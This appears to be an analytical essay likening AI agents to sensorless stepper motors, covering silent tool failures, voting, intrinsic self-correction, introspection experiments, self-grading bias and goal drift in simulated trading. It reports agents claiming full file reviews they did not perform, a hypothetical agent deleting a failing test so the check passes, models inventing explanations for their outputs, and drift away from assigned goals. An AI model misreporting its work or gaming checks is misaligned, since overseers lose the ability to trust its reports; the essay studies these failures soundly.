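If each vote is right 99 percent of the time (*p* = 0.99) and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win (*k* = 3), a wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, and the system would solve the whole puzzle 34 percent of the time. Requiring a four-vote lead raises this to 99 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. In the actual run, MAKER required a three-vote lead and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. It completed every move correctly.

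Errors were not fully independent, because the model repeatedly made mistakes on a few positions. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced correlated errors by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since such answers were more often wrong. Trying to repair badly formatted answers instead led to more steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every step is small and similar to the others, the strategy is known in advance, and a few lines of text describe the whole state. Each step has one right answer, so ordinary code can count identical votes. MAKER also settles each vote before it makes the move, so a wrong vote has no effect on the outside world. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test reliability over many steps. An agent that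 writes a report or repairs a program, however, has many acceptable next steps, and two good answers may not match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues have tried a version that also uses voting to divide up the task, but so far only in preliminary tests such as multiplying large numbers.

Voting also doesn't measure the actual state. Each call calculates the disks' new positions and passes them to the next call without reading a real board. In this respect, MAKER works like a stepper controller's counter. If a robot were moving real disks and dropped one, the vote could be unanimous and still give the wrong position for that disk.

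## What changes when a system can reason about its own state

A stepper controller applies the same fixed rule to every command, while an agent can read the record of its own work and draw conclusions from it. This ability helps the agent in some ways and harms it in others, so we have to judge the comparison one point at a time.

| Point of comparison | Stepper motor without a sensor | Agent | Verdict |
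|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the believed state | A count of commands sent | Often a list of commands and their status messages | Holds when the messages don't depend on the result |
| Effect of one error | Every later position is off | Later steps use the wrong file or number | Holds until something measures or resets the state |
| Contradictory evidence | The controller receives none | The agent can compare a result with earlier facts | Fails in the agent's favour |
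| Extra measurements | Only when the program includes a homing run | At any step, if a tool can read the state | Fails in the agent's favour |
| Response to doubt | None | The agent can stop and ask | Fails in the agent's favour |
| Judging a measurement | Subtraction, once someone adds a sensor | The model that made the error may also judge it | Fails against the agent |
| The target | Stays as commanded | Can change during the task | Fails against the agent |
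| The final report | A number | An account that can persuade a reader | Fails against the agent |

*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which the comparison holds at first. An agent issues a command to open a door, predicts that the door is now open, and plans a route through it, but the door has stayed shut, which is the equivalent of a motor's lost step. The agent will soon fail to enter the next room, and that failure gives it evidence that a bare motor controller never gets. Song and Cai warn that the agent may still rely on its earlier prediction and plan badly again.

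### When reasoning is enough and when it isn't

Suppose a shop's database lists 100 units of a product. A delivery of 50 arrives, and an agent sends a command to add them. The service replies "OK", but it may or may not have saved the change. The table shows what the agent would see in each case.

| Agent's command | Reply if the service saved the change | Reply if it lost the change |
|---|---|---|
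| Read the stock level | 100 | 100 |
| Add 50 | OK | OK |
| Email the manager that the delivery has arrived | Sent | Sent |
| List all products with fewer than 120 units | The product is not on the list | The product is on the list |

If the agent runs all four commands and the change is lost, it can find the error by reasoning. It read 100 and added 50, so the product should have 150 units and shouldn't be on the list. The contradiction is in the agent's context even if it requested the list for another purpose.

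If the agent stops after the email, the two columns are identical. A model's output depends only on its context and some random sampling, so it would give the same answers with the same probabilities in both cases. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds of a lost change after the replies = odds before × P(replies | lost) / P(replies | saved)

The first three replies are equally likely whether or not the service lost the change, so the ratio of the two likelihoods is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the service loses one change in a thousand, an agent that reasons perfectly will still put the risk at one in a thousand, and it can't improve that estimate without another measurement.

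Control engineers call a system *observable* if its commands and outputs over some period are enough to work out the state it started in. In a linear system, the state *x* and the output *y* follow

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k),  y(k) = C x(k)

where *u* is the command. With *n* numbers in the state, the system is observable exactly when the matrices C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked on top of one another, have rank *n*. For a motor whose only unknown is the shaft's position, *n* is 1 and A is 1, because an old slip persists. Without a sensor the output doesn't depend on the shaft at all, so C is 0, the rank is 0, and no calculation can recover the position. An encoder makes C equal to 1, and the position becomes observable.

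The shop's stock level is observable in this sense, because reading it again would distinguish the two cases. The agent only has to issue the command to read it, which is its greatest advantage over a bare motor controller.

But the new measurement has to give a different result depending on whether the step worked. Listing a folder through the same faulty path that created it, as in the Gemini CLI example, may give the same reply whether or not the folder is in the right place. Sometimes the agent also has no command to read the state, as when its tool for a network can't list posts. The Mars Climate Sounder's engineers had the same problem near the poles, where they couldn't use the atmosphere to measure the size of a slip.

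### Knowing the inside and knowing the outside

Some researchers have asked whether models can observe their own internal states. That ability differs from knowing whether a database saved a change, although both might pass for "self-awareness" in an agent.

The best-known experiments come from Anthropic, which first released them in October 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) when it was about to talk about a given word, such as "dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words, added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

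Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and position. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own text. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting the same concepts didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

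Later studies have repeated the basic result in other models, with some disagreement over what it means. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested models that also process images, the best rate was 38 percent, with three false alarms in 972 trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models often detect an injection but name the wrong concept, with "apple" a common guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that the detection is accurate but asks whether the model represents its own state or merely reacts to an irregularity.

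None of these abilities would detect a lost step. An injection changes something inside the model, but a lost database change leaves the model as it would have been if the change had been saved. An agent with perfect introspection would correctly report its belief that the shop has 150 units, but the belief would still be wrong. This is like a motor controller reading its step counter correctly after the motor has missed a step.

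An agent could still benefit from knowing which of its beliefs came from a reading and which it had only assumed, because it would then know what to check. Lindsey found some ability of this sort. Models could name a concept injected while they read a sentence and also copy the sentence correctly, so they hadn't confused the two. But he stresses that the models usually failed and that the setting was unnatural, which makes this weak evidence about agents at work.

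A model's confidence might also guide its checks. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) links a graded confidence signal inside the model to whether it detects and corrects a mistake. This signal could help with mistakes in the model's reasoning. After a silent failure, though, the model's confidence would probably stay high, because its command was right and the reply looked normal.

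### Checking an answer without new evidence

An agent that doesn't measure anything can still reread and revise its work. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction* when the model gets no outside information between its first answer and its revision.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and then use the review to answer again. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one round of review and 89.0 percent after two, a net loss of 13 correct answers. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the reviewing as soon as an answer was correct, accuracy rose to 97.5 percent. Earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on such a key.

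The answer key helps because it protects right answers. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and a review fixes a wrong answer with probability *f* and spoils a right one with probability *h*. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p) × f − p × h

When 95 percent of a model's answers are right (*p* = 0.95), a review improves accuracy only if the fraction of wrong answers it fixes (*f*) is more than 19 times the fraction of right answers it spoils (*h*). A model that spoils 2 percent of its right answers would have to fix more than 38 percent of its wrong ones. A careless review does more harm when the model is more accurate, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

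Newer models do better, especially on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of problem. In SAT problems, the model has to assign true or false to variables so that a logical formula comes out true. An answer can be very hard to find but is easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE consists of expert-level questions. The table gives percentages of all answers.

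| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE multiple choice | 13.5 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open questions | 80.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 82.3 |

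Reviewing SAT answers removed about two thirds of the errors on average and almost never made a right answer wrong. On the BBEH multiple-choice questions, Haiku made slightly more right answers wrong than it corrected. Across the BBEH subtasks, reviewing helped more where other models rated the answers as easier to verify.

Stav and colleagues didn't compare a review with answering the question several times and taking the most common answer. Huang and colleagues had found that such voting did better than debate between copies of a model when both used the same number of responses. Some of the gains may therefore come from having a second attempt. On SAT, however, a fresh attempt would probably have lost some right answers, so the models do seem to have been checking.

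The answer to a SAT problem can be checked using only the problem itself. An agent can sometimes find its mistakes in arithmetic or logic from the information it already has, but it can find a lost step that way only if a later result contradicts it.

### The same error in someone else's words

Models are also better at finding mistakes that don't appear to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same error either in a model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message. The model objected when the user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the claim was in its own answer, it ended the answer without correcting it.

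Tsui defined the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

If a model reached the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's error and 28 percent after its own, its blind spot would be 65 percent, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot for 14 models without extended reasoning was 64.5 percent. Those models were able to correct the errors but usually didn't when the errors were their own.

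The cause seems to be largely in training. Ordinary training examples almost never show a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, and training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76 percent. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

These figures come from planted errors, and Tsui cautions that they don't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. When errors that models had made and missed appeared in a user's message, the models caught 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share the models knew enough to catch, since they may have missed the rest through lack of knowledge or for another reason.

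Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, moved a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", word for word from an agent's recorded reasoning into a user's message, a tool result or an entry in the agent's memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the most effective of these placements raised the rate at which the agent openly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected a wrong calculation in its own reasoning, but did so in 87 percent of cases when the calculation appeared as a memory.

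Each combination had only 30 trials, and the external versions showed the model a second copy of the claim, which may have drawn attention to it. In a further test on one model, Chen and colleagues found that setting the claim apart and changing its label each accounted for part of the gain.

Final answers didn't improve, because agents had often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Leaving the error unmentioned is fine in a mathematics problem, but in a long task the uncorrected figure stays in the agent's notes, and the agent may use it in a later session.

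### When the judge is also the author

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when models graded their own code. A model wrote a fix for a real software problem and rated the fix's correctness from 0 to 10, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the user supplied the code. The researchers then ran the project's tests to see which fixes worked.

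The chance that a working fix got a higher rating than a failing one (the AUROC) was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the code in its next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one turn. When the model rated code it had just written, ratings rose most for failing fixes, which are the ones a check needs to catch. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and giving it more room to reason didn't consistently help.

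A developer can easily reduce this bias by having the model review its work in a new conversation. That doesn't help if the reviewer repeats the original misunderstanding. If each check catches 90 percent of errors and the checks are independent, three checks will miss one error in a thousand. But if half of all errors come from an ambiguous instruction that the model misreads the same way every time, at least half will survive any number of checks.

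A motor's encoder doesn't have this problem, because whatever makes the rotor slip has no influence on the encoder's count. An agent's check is most like this when the evidence and the comparison both come from outside the model, as when ordinary code compares a read-back with the user's original request. Song and Cai try an intermediate approach, in which a small separate model, trained on real outcomes, predicts what each action will do, and the agent reconsiders when its own prediction differs. In simulation this raised success from 66.8 to 83.8 percent, but the agent in those tests was a program that imitated GPT-4o mini's behaviour.

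### Explaining an anomaly away

If the stock agent does see the product on the low-stock list, it may conclude that the list is out of date and carry on. A closed-loop motor controller can't do this, because it can't come up with a reason to ignore a difference between the commanded and measured positions.

Sometimes the explanation is right, since services do return old data. An agent that always trusted its latest reading would also make mistakes, such as publishing a post twice. The danger is that an agent can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

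In one of Lindsey's experiments, he showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced an unrelated answer such as "bread". When he asked if the model had meant to say that, it usually called the answer an accident. He then repeated the test but injected the concept of bread into the model's activations while it read the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often and made up a reason for it. In one case it withdrew its reason as bizarre. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" only after the forced answer, didn't have the same effect.

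So the model was using a trace of its earlier state to judge whether an output was its own, and when that trace was false, it made up an explanation to match. Even without injected concepts, real agents carry wrong beliefs from one step to the next, and they can explain those beliefs just as fluently.

The same fluency affects the final report. A stepper's counter can be wrong, but it stores only a position, with no claim that anyone checked it. As described earlier, agents that hadn't opened every file they were asked to review often reported a full review. A reader can take the detail and confidence of such a report as evidence that the agent did the work.

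### When the goal moves instead of the position

When a stepper motor slips, its position changes but its controller's target stays the same. An agent can also lose its target, which researchers call *goal drift*. This differs from drift between the actual and believed state, because the agent may know the actual state exactly and still be working towards the wrong goal.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a test fails. After many attempts, the agent is only trying to stop the failure message, so it deletes the test. It then lists the folder and confirms that the test is gone. The believed state matches the actual one, and the read-back passes because the agent compared the result with its new goal instead of the user's.

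Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent had instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the available stocks served one aim or the other. News articles and emails from colleagues then pushed it towards the opposite aim, but none contained an order to change. All four models drifted to some degree. A more emphatic instruction reduced the drift considerably. With that instruction, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

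*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with later models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. The later models then took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

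The score was

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money

which is 0 if everything is in the right stocks and 1 if everything is in the wrong ones. In a longer version of the test, where the instructions set a temporary goal first, most models put each quarter's new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. An agent that inherits 80 million dollars in the wrong stocks and invests 20 million correctly would score 0.8, although every purchase it made was right.

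That looks much like a stepper motor after a slip, making correct moves from an uncorrected starting point. Menon and colleagues count it as goal drift because the instructions covered the whole budget, including existing holdings. It could equally be a failure to apply the right goal to the state the agent had inherited. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions spelled out that the whole budget included existing holdings.

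### Why better models might close the gap

The best argument for optimism is that an agent can catch a silent failure by routinely checking its results, without first suspecting that something is wrong. In the e-commerce tests described earlier, an agent that repeated every important lookup would have seen both the wrong value and the correct one, however bad it was at spotting suspicious data.

Training can teach agents habits such as checking their results. If developers reward an agent for the actual final state of a database rather than for its closing message, runs with useful checks of the database will earn more reward, and the agent should learn to make them. Models' blind spot for their own errors shrank after a modest amount of training on corrections and is small in reasoning models, which supports this view. Goal drift under ordinary pressure has also nearly disappeared in newer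 models.

Models may also have abilities they don't use. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B detected injected concepts in 10.8 percent of trials. Removing the internal signal associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8 percent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 percent. The researchers suspect that models learn during training to deny having internal states. If training similarly suppresses a model's sense of what it has and hasn't verified, better training might bring it out.

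### Why they might not

An agent can't check everything, and it chooses what to check using the same understanding that led to the error. An agent that has misread "net price" as "gross price" will check that it saved the gross price, and the check will pass. A silent failure also gives the agent no reason to check one step rather than another.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help with this. In Kraishan's fault tests, the reasoning models reported fewer problems than their counterparts.

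As models learn to fix the errors they can detect, a larger share of the remaining errors will also be ones they judge to be correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors. That comparison involved only a few older models. Stav and colleagues' figures give mixed support. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of their five models, fixed only 9 percent of its wrong answers to open BBEH questions, the lowest share of any model. But it fixed the second-highest share on the multiple-choice version, and all of its SAT errors.

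People give better agents longer tasks. If an agent makes a tenth as many undetected errors per step but runs for ten times as many steps, its user can expect just as many undetected errors by the end of the run.

The optimistic case is more convincing for lost steps in the strict sense, where an agent gave the right command, the change didn't happen, and a tool can read the result. Checking such a change takes little judgement, and developers can train agents to do it or have the harness do it. The pessimistic case is stronger where the agent misunderstood the request or no tool can read the outcome. Developers could test whether agents are getting better at checking by counting how often each new model reads back an important change when nothing in the reply looks wrong.
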